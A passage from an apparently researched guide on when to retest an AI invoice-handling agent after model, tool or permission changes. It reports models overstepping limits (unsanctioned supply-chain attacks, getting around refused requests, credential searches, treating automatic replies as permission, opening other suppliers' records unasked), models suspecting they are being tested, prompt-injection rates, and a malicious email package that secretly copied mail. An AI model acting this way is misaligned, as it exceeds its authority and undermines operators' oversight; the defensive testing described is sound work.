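The accounts agent could surprise its owners in a smaller way. Suppose its invoice tool can also return a monthly report as a spreadsheet. The old model mixed up the columns and never got anything useful from it, so nobody considered the report a way to get Birch's prices. If the new model reads spreadsheets well, it can get those prices from the report as soon as it replaces the old one.

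### Astra, Sol and the limits of a task

A more capable model may also keep going where its predecessor would have given up. Tests of Astra and Sol gave conflicting evidence on this.

AISI based one test on incidents like its own in July, when agents attacked an open-source project during a hacking exercise. AISI traced 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in that incident to one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, although several models had attempted the same challenge. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model under test had a hacking task with a stated target, a record of failed attempts, and internet access that someone seemed to have left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. The researchers generated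 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that normally block hacking) switched off.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 6.3% of its runs and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Nobody had asked the models to attack anything outside the target. The GPT-5.5 result comes from a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to get past a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

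Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most during early testing. Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs of these scenarios, while Sol never asked. The program running the test always gave the same automatic reply, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. When the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the same ten scenarios, runs with unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

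The main doubt about these results is whether Astra knew the setting was a simulation. Souly and colleagues believe such awareness may explain some of the behaviour, but they still find it concerning. The exact rate also depends on how the test is built. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes an earlier AISI run in which Astra showed the behaviour in only 60 of 499 samples (12%). AISI made its simulation more realistic between early testing and its own report, though that may not explain the whole difference.

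The newer model did better in OpenAI's own tests, reported in the same card. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a vulnerable service nearby as a decoy. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't prove Astra would respect every limit in other settings.

The test most like the case of the accounts agent's missing order number puts a barrier, such as a refused request, in the way of an office task. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol but more flags for searching for credentials. An operator who reads only the overall result could miss that a new model does worse on the one behaviour that matters for its agent.

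Whether the new model in this pair is safer therefore depends on which shortcut the task encourages, and the company has to find out by testing with its own invoices.

### Prompt-injection results for successive models

Developers' system cards give prompt injection rates for successive models, but two rates are comparable only if they come from the same test with the same settings. These pairs nearly meet that condition. The Anthropic figures come from press accounts of the company's system cards, in VentureBeat and in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

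| Test | Older model | Newer model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Anthropic's browser test, per attempt, thinking on, no safeguards | Sonnet 4.6: 50.7% | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | VentureBeat |

The newer model did better in every pair. The share of hidden instructions that OpenAI's models resisted in its own automated attacks also rose, from 96.23% to 99.79%.

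It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the models. OpenAI says the Astra version that Gray Swan tested had safeguards enabled but doesn't say the same of Sol, so the safeguards may account for some of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5%. Safeguards can matter more than the model. In the browser test, they cut Opus 4.8's rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, and with safeguards on and thinking off, no attack worked in any of the 129 environments. The Decoder reports zero successes in 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5. That is an excellent result, but it is hard to count as an improvement over Opus 4.8 without knowing the settings used for both. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

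Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% is a weak basis for choosing a supplier, because the two developers may have used different versions of the attacks and different safeguards. A company that rents a model also needs to ask which of those safeguards come with it.

### What developers re-evaluate, and what they leave to the operator

OpenAI evaluates its models during development. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on a few days of internal results, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level. For a model at this level, OpenAI says it must guard against misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model itself, both during development and before release. It also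 introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even its own staff from using a model.

Developers run these checks before any customer has the model. An operator benefits from them, but they serve a different purpose from the operator's own tests. A developer assessing whether a model can break into hardened systems has no reason to test whether it will put one supplier's prices in an email to another.

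Even when a test covers the right threat, its results may not apply to an agent with different tools. According to VentureBeat, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The accounts agent resembles neither set-up, so these rates may not apply to it.

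Developers also change their tests for reasons unrelated to the operator. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests, one for connectors and one for search and function-calling, because recent models score almost perfectly on them. This makes sense for measuring progress, but those tests were among the closest to what the accounts agent does.

### Changes that keep the model's name

An agent's behaviour can shift a great deal while the inventory still shows the same model.

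**Standing instructions** can outweigh a new model. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately tricky office tasks with and without a policy that told them when to stop and ask the user:

| Unauthorised transactions | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

A company that switched from Sol to Astra and lost the policy in the same release would be hardly any safer than before. Anthropic likewise found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

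The **reasoning budget**, meaning how much the model may think before it acts, affects both its ability and its test results. AISI has shown that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. In the browser test, slightly more attacks succeeded when the model thought more. More thinking may also make tests less trustworthy. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator quoted in the Astra card, found signs that the model suspected a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

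**Context length** is how much text the model can take in at once. If the window grows, the accounts agent's program might paste in a year's correspondence instead of a week's, all of it untrusted input. If a task outgrows the window, many programs replace the earlier text with a summary and continue from there. The summary could leave out a limit such as "only the sender's invoices", or make a supplier's claim look like the company's own note. Souly and colleagues started most of their scenarios from such a summary because long-running agents depend on them, and because summaries had played a part in AISI's July incident.

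The **agent framework** is the program around the model, and an update may change its defaults. The automatic "proceed" message in AISI's test is a standard feature of a common testing framework. If an update made the accounts agent's framework answer the model's questions with a message like that, the agent might mistake it for the clerk's approval.

**Fine-tuning** means training the model further on chosen examples. If the company fine-tuned its model on old replies in which staff had sometimes filled in a missing order number from a similar invoice, the model could learn to do the same. The team should treat a fine-tuned model as a new one, even if its name stays the same.

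A provider can also **update a hosted model under the same name**. The Astra card notes that its comparison figures for models already on sale may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. The inventory therefore needs more than the model's name. If the provider offers dated versions, the company should use one and record it. Otherwise, A13 can become false without anyone at the company changing the agent.

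### A minimum retest for a model swap

A model swap doesn't always call for another joint exercise, but the team should at least do the following in the test copy:

1. Change only the model. If new instructions or a new framework are due in the same release, test those separately.
2. Send the ordinary tasks and have someone judge the results.
3. Send the old attacks, then some new ones written against the new model. CAISI's hijacking tests showed how far an old set can understate the risk.
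4. Repeat the scenarios that have no attacker, in which the agent lacks something it needs to finish the job.
5. Try the paths that the team rated Low, or left out, because the old model couldn't complete them.
6. Check that every alert still fires, and read some traces for tool calls that the old model never made.

Suppose the company does this before the tool owner has limited the invoice tool to the sender's own records. Each attack email and each email with a missing number goes to each model five times. The figures are invented:

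| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches another supplier's records, 80 old attack emails | 142 of 400 (36%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| The same, 40 attack emails written against the new model | 70 of 200 (35%) | 54 of 200 (27%) |
| Alert fires when an attack reaches those records | 208 of 212 (98%) | 41 of 70 (59%) |
| Opens another supplier's records unasked, 20 honest emails with a missing number | 8 of 100 (8%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |
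| Usable drafts for ordinary emails | 372 of 400 (93%) | 388 of 400 (97%) |

The first and last rows show that the new model ignores nearly all the old attacks and writes better replies. Most of the gain against attacks disappears when the red team writes emails for this particular model, and the remaining gap between 35% and 27% could be chance. A manager who saw only the first and last rows would miss this and approve the new model at once.

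The missed alerts all have the same cause. In 29 runs the new model got Birch's prices from the monthly report, which the finance log records as a single entry without suppliers' names. Assumption A10 was still true, because it covered the logging of names only for searches. The agent never needed the report, so the tool owner removes it from the agent's tool.

The fourth row would worry the company most. The old model usually told the supplier that it couldn't find the order number, but the new one keeps looking until it finds something. Adding a line to the standing instructions might reduce this, and the team can test that in an afternoon. Limiting the invoice tool to the sender's own records would prevent the problem under either model, so the company schedules that fix sooner and keeps the old model until the fix is ready. Then the team repeats the affected rows. The clerk should also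 review a dozen of the new model's bad drafts, because better-written drafts may be harder to reject.

### Do models change too often for this?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, GPT-6.2 Astra was on the open market about two weeks before AISI's report of 1 December, so the two releases were roughly eleven weeks apart. A small company that ran a full exercise for each release would soon either give up testing or refuse to upgrade. Refusing to upgrade is also risky if the older model is as much easier to hijack as Sol appears to be.

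The objection is a good reason not to repeat everything. It applies less to the shorter retest, because a program can run most of it overnight and people only have to write new attacks and read traces. The company can also skip a release that offers it no benefit.

The amount of retesting needed after a model swap depends mostly on where the controls are. Once the invoice tool returns only the sender's records, the team mainly has to check that this limit and the logging of refused searches still work. If the only protection were a sentence in the standing instructions, the team would have to retest whether each new model follows it. Frequent model changes are therefore a reason to move limits out of the prompt and into ordinary code.

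The objection is strongest when the provider replaces a hosted model without notice, because the company can then retest only after the new version has started handling suppliers' emails. For an agent with broad permissions, that is a reason to choose a provider that offers fixed versions.

A threat model can also become outdated when the company keeps the same AI model, because attackers can upgrade theirs. After AISI's December result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The centre also cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. For the accounts agent, the likelier change is that a fraudster with little skill can have a model write a hundred versions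 of the poisoned email and adjust them after each failure. If the company rated an attack path Low because few attackers had the skill for it, that rating may be out of date even though the agent hasn't changed.

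## Noticing changes and deciding how much to redo

At the invented company, an administrator could give the accounts agent edit rights in the finance system without telling anyone who works on the agent. A trigger is useless if nobody notices the change, so the company needs to automatically compare the running agent with the one it reviewed. It then needs a quick way to decide how much testing each difference requires.

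### An inventory that a program can check

The baseline already includes an inventory of the agent's parts. A program can check it if each entry holds an exact value, such as a dated model version, a package version or the list of permissions on a credential. For longer texts, the inventory can store a fingerprint (or hash), a short code computed from the text that changes if even one letter is altered.

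Each tool has two texts worth fingerprinting: the description the model reads and the schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. Ready-made software offers little help with this. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined eight products that connect to MCP servers or scan them. They ran four against a test server that changed a file-reading tool mid-session, removing a restriction and adding an argument for a web address but keeping the tool's name and description. They judged the other four from source code or documentation. None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine made the user approve the widened tool again. *ETDI* (2025) had already described the same gap.

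Changes on the server side are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address. In 40.6%, a description or destination changed while every identifier stayed the same, although many of these servers had only reworded a description. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

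The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan's figures leave out changes to the tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and latest versions of 515 servers. The latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

Reviewing every changed fingerprint could therefore take a lot of time. In 604 releases of 39 servers, Ameur and colleagues counted 2,004 changes to existing tool definitions, of which 807 affected only a title or description. They propose requiring approval only when a new schema might allow calls that the old one did not, which would have left 645 changes to approve. But this rule ignores descriptions, where an outsider could hide an instruction for the accounts agent's model. The company should fingerprint both the schema and the description, and use the rule only to rank schema changes.

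An organisation can avoid much of this work by pinning versions, or running one exact release until someone decides to upgrade. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions that the organisation regularly verifies. Pinning doesn't help with a server that another firm hosts, because that firm can change it at any time. For such servers, the agent's program has to compare the tool list with the approved fingerprints each time it fetches the list.

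### The postmark-mcp package

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that a tool still does the same thing. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, was stealing users' mail. Versions up to 1.0.15 had worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The agent received only confirmation that its email had been sent. The package's entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

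Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day reached the attacker, but this is mostly guesswork. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi also sells a product that detects such changes.

The package had a shorter track record than its version number suggested. Koi describes it as part of developers' daily work, but iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* dates the first release to 15 September and the malicious code to two days later. Postmark says the package was not its own and that someone had impersonated the company. Anyone who approved the package because of its clean record was relying on about two days of history from an unknown publisher.

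If the accounts agent had used this package as its sending tool, the company's checks would have differed greatly in value:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Publisher's identity in the inventory | Shows before installation that Postmark is not the publisher |
| Pinned version | Keeps the agent on 1.0.15 until someone approves the upgrade |
| Fingerprints of description and schema | Probably match, since Koi reports that nothing else changed |
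| Comparison of the code | Shows one new line with an outside address |
| Test email in the copy of production | Shows an extra recipient in the test mail server's log |

The test email takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to read code. A more careful attacker could get past it by having the package behave properly for the first month, so the company should also check the recipients of outgoing mail in production.

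The developer deleted the package from the public registry after Koi contacted him, but that didn't remove it from users' machines. A company with an inventory could have found out within minutes whether it was affected.

Honest updates can also change a tool's behaviour without changing its definition. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent the same call to two versions of DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases. Both were in read-only mode, but version 0.22.2 changed the database, while 0.22.6 rejected the call. The update fixed a flaw that a rollback would bring back, so the company should treat a rollback as a change too. The flaw also shows why A2 relies on the agent's credentials and not on a tool's read-only setting.

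Kim and Kang also tested what happens when a tool changes while a call is waiting for approval. In all 12 delayed calls, the model had left out the recipient because the old default was safe, and the call then ran with the new version's default. The company should let pending calls finish, or cancel them, before upgrading a tool.

### Permissions granted and permissions approved

The inventory lists the approved permissions. The program should check the finance system and the mail host for the permissions actually granted. Any permission granted but not approved is either a mistake or an unreported change. The six agencies advise organisations to log changes to identities and privileges and to audit them regularly for drift. They also recommend regularly comparing the register of approved agents with the agents that are running.

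It also helps to list the permissions the agent has used recently. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Unused permissions rarely cause complaints, so they tend to stay until somebody looks for them.

A team that approves each permission separately can miss a dangerous combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that can't open sensitive data but can approve someone else's request to do so. If the accounts agent could approve access requests, a supplier's email might lead it to give a fraudster access to the finance system, even though the agent's own access stayed read-only.

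### A release check and its blind spots

The company can combine these comparisons in a release check, which blocks a new version if it differs from the baseline in any way that nobody has reviewed. The same program should run every night, since permissions and outside servers can change without a release. One night's results might look like this, with invented values:

| Item | Baseline | Live system | Result |
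|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Fingerprint 7c1e | Fingerprint b920 | Allowed: change record 31, new sign-off |
| PDF reader | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | Allowed: partial review 12 |
| Finance credentials | Read invoices | Read and edit invoices | **Blocked: no review** |
| Finance log | New entries every hour | Last entry three days old | **Blocked: no review** |

A change record or review number should cover only the exact values someone examined. Otherwise a developer could reuse the number for the new sign-off when adding "resolve every query" to the same instructions.

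A release check can also look for new threats. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026), a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, describes an open-source scanner called TITO. It reads an agent's code, finds tools and data flows, and sorts possible threats by the layers of the MAESTRO framework. For a sample agent with five tools, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds.

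TITO can run on every pull request, which is a developer's proposal to merge new code. It reports the threats that the proposal adds and can block the merge if one is serious enough. A developer who adds a tool then sees the resulting threats while they are still easy to fix. Leath and Huang say that teams using TITO consistently change how they write code, but they give no figures, and the post comes from the team that built TITO.

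The scanner reads code, so it concentrates on the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers. It could detect the accounts agent's sending tool, since a developer has to connect that tool. But it would miss an administrator granting edit rights in the finance system, the signing server's operator changing a description, or a provider updating a hosted model under the same name. It would also miss that the clerk has stopped reading short drafts. Leath and Huang plan to add a feature that detects when a threat model is outdated.

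AI can help draft the review. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* describes an agent that writes and updates threat models for the company's own features. The feature team then checks the draft against how the feature works, removes false alarms and adds missing threats before security staff review it. A small company could do the same, as long as whoever checks the draft knows the live system.

### Three responses to a change

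After noticing a change, the company can just record it, do a partial review, or do a full re-run. In a partial review, it re-examines and retests the affected attack paths. In a full re-run, it builds a new threat model from the current system and runs a new joint exercise.

The research offers principles for deciding how much to redo, but no settled thresholds. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that many changes don't need complete reauthorisation, and that reviewers should compare what the agent may effectively do before and after a change, whatever its size. *VITAL* (2026), on agents in drug development, favours revalidation based on risk because nobody can test every combination of inputs and tool states. In the related field of auditing AI developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds no consensus yet on which changes should trigger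 a new certification.

A workable rule for the invented company is:

1. **Record only** if every assumption still holds, no new text reaches the model, no new action or exit becomes possible, and every control and alert still works as before.
2. **Partial review** if one of those conditions fails but the team can list every affected path.
3. **Full re-run** if the agent can now complete something more serious without a person, if most paths lose a control or log they rely on, or if the team can't list the affected paths.

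If two reviewers disagree, the company uses the higher level. A partial review should become a full re-run if it uncovers a path the team didn't expect and can't quickly close.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a stricter system, in which each agent's approval lists the changes that would void it. These include new access, more consequential actions, the loss of a critical control, and a model change that could alter tested behaviour. The company can use this list to check its own rule. Some tests can still be valid after an approval lapses, so a new model may need fresh approval but only a partial review.

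Old logs can reduce retesting, within limits. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how far a company can judge a proposed change by replaying recorded runs. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two stricter gates, which are checks that refuse some of an agent's actions. The log couldn't show what the agent would have tried after being refused. When the researchers restarted only the runs that the new gates would have blocked, using saved states, they reached the same decisions as a live test while making half as many agent calls.

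The planned limit on the invoice tool raises the same problem. Old logs show which of the agent's searches the tool would have refused, but not whether the agent would then have looked for the data elsewhere. During tests, the team should save the agent's state before each search so that it can restart the agent from those points later.

### Who decides, and what stays off

The agent owner proposes a level for each change and can approve a record-only change alone. For the other two levels, someone who didn't request the change should confirm the level. At the invented company, this could be the head of finance systems, who already has the authority to stop an exercise. The manager who wants to save the clerk an hour a day shouldn't decide that the sending tool needs no review.

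The new tool, permission or model stays out of production until the review is complete, and the previously reviewed version keeps running. If the change is already live, the company should reverse it or turn off the affected tool. The six agencies recommend being able to return an agent to a version known to behave well, which requires keeping that version and its settings.

A security fix may need different treatment, because waiting leaves a known flaw open. The company could install an urgent fix after one quick test and finish the partial review within two working days. Someone other than the person installing the fix should agree that it is urgent, because otherwise routine upgrades could be labelled urgent too.

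### Ten changes to the accounts agent

The table applies the rule to ten changes, including the three that the company is planning.

| Change | Response | What the team does | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sign-off on replies | Record only | Records the new text and fingerprint | Nothing stays off |
| Local tool that converts dates | Record only | Confirms that it connects to nothing | Nothing stays off |
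| Security fix for the PDF reader | Partial review | Sends the poisoned PDFs again | If urgent, the fix goes live after a quick test |
| Access to couriers' delivery notes | Partial review | Hides instructions in test notes | The agent can't read the notes |
| **Newer language model** | Partial review | Runs the minimum retest for a model swap | The old model stays in use |
| New description for a signing tool already in use | Partial review | Reads the text and repeats that tool's scenarios | The signing tool stays off |
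| Finance log no longer reaches the security team | Full re-run, unless someone restores the log | Checks the entries that the alerts missed | Invoice lookups stay off |
| Memory kept between emails | Full re-run | Adds attacks that unfold over several emails | Memory stays off |
| **Tool that sends email without approval** | Full re-run | Replaces the clerk as a control and tests the new one | The clerk keeps sending the drafts |
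| **Document-signing server** | Full re-run | Traces paths to signed contracts and through the server's text | The server stays disconnected |

A new model could affect every path, but the team can list those paths and retest them automatically. The sending tool and the signing server each let the agent complete a more serious action, sending an email or signing a contract, without a person involved. If the company wants both, it should test them together in one full re-run, which would take less work than two and also cover attacks that need both.

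### What the three levels save

Suppose the company eventually runs several agents and makes 40 changes to them a month. If it did a full re-run for each one, at three person-days apiece, the work would take 120 person-days, or about six people's full working month. The figures are invented, as is the split in this table:

| Response | Changes per month | Person-days each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
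| Record only | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Partial review | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Full re-run | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **All changes** | **40** | | **13** |

Three person-days is a low estimate for a full re-run, since a two-day exercise with eight people would take 16. At 16 person-days per full re-run, treating every change alike would take 640 person-days, and using the three levels would take 39. The company would still save most of the work, but each full re-run would take a lot of staff time, which is another reason to combine large changes.

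The saving depends on classifying the changes correctly. If one of the 30 record-only changes actually adds another sending tool, the company has saved three days by leaving a serious attack path untested. To catch such mistakes, somebody could pick three record-only changes at random each month and give them a partial review. At half a day each, this would add 1.5 days a month.

### Small changes that add up

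Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a large change. Suppose the number of drafts the clerk checks rises by 10% a month, from 200 a day to about 293 after four months. No single increase looks alarming, but together they make A4 false, because nobody has tested whether she can read that many.

An attacker can deliberately split a harmful change into small steps. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes "gradual behavior drift", in which harmless-looking changes slowly make a tool malicious. Ameur and colleagues tested a two-step version. A tool first begins to accept extra arguments without naming them, and a later version names one that sends data to an outside address. A reviewer who looks only for new named arguments finds none in the first step. The second step adds a named argument, but the previous version would already have accepted it.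 Only a comparison with the original shows that the tool has gained a new way to send data out.

The release check should therefore compare the live agent with the baseline every time. Leath and Huang's scanner compares a proposed change with the code it will be merged into. This keeps the report short, but a large change can appear as several small ones. A company can use both comparisons, one for the developer and one for the reviewer.

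The baseline must stay fixed when the company records a change. The company keeps a list of approved differences, each with its review, and starts a new baseline only after a full re-run. It also needs to limit how long the list can grow. For example, it could require a full re-run once partial reviews prompted by changes to tools, permissions or data sources have together covered half of the attack paths. A model retest would not count towards that limit, because it involves every path at once.

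### Event triggers and fixed dates

Fixed review dates are useful even with a good release check, because event triggers depend on someone or something noticing the event. A hosted model can change without notice, and a clerk can become less careful over several months. A permission that the agent no longer needs may also produce no event, because nothing about the permission has changed.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) provides a little evidence on how often to check an agent for changes. It measured how one company's agent drifted between evaluations. It estimates that after about five weeks without testing or new releases, the company could no longer tell whether performance had changed by as much as the largest change a release had caused. The estimate is based on only 14 batches of tests, and its 95% range is 1 to 21 weeks. The study measured general performance, not resistance to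 attack, and it notes that an agent with fixed model versions would probably drift less. Five weeks is therefore a reasonable first guess at how often to test an agent on a hosted model, but a poor basis for a general rule.

The two approaches work well together. AWS warns that untested controls weaken unnoticed as attacks evolve and settings drift, and advises assessing riskier agents more often. The accounts agent could have an automatic comparison every night, a test with a small set of old attacks and ordinary emails every month, and a full re-run at least once a year. Whoever reviews the monthly results can also remove permissions the agent hasn't used.

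Some triggers come from outside the agent:

- **An incident** shows that at least one expected control failed, so the team reviews the path and every other path that relies on the same control.
- **A near miss** deserves the same review. If the clerk discards a draft containing Birch's prices, no data has leaked, but everything before her has failed.
- **A new attack technique** may open a path that the team had excluded. When Koi published its report, any company whose agent sent email through an outside package had a reason to check the recipients.

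The same rule then sets the level of review. A new technique that works against one kind of attachment may need only a partial review, while an incident that nobody can explain calls for a full re-run.

### What the law requires and what agencies advise

Most official texts on reassessing agents are advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents throughout development under changed conditions, including different tools, models and access to resources. They also recommend regular outside reviews of privileged systems and updates to risk models as attacks change. Their best-practice sections don't list the changes that should trigger a new threat model, so a company has to write its own list.

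The UK's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI says developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which grew out of that code, takes a similar approach. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, recommends that organisations plan periodic reviews and decide how often to hold them. None of these texts would determine whether the courier notes need half a day or a full re-run.

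The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change made after the system reaches the market or enters use that the provider had not planned for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The duty falls mainly on providers, but a company that substantially modifies another firm's high-risk system can take on the provider's obligations.

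These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recruiter's CV-scoring system would probably count as high-risk, but an agent that answers suppliers' questions about invoices probably would not. Banks and other designated financial firms have separate testing duties under DORA.

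For the accounts agent, then, the three levels of review would be the company's own policy. A legal assessment also has a different aim from a threat model. The sending tool might not change the agent's intended purpose, and so might require no new conformity assessment even in a high-risk system, but the company's rule still requires a full re-run.
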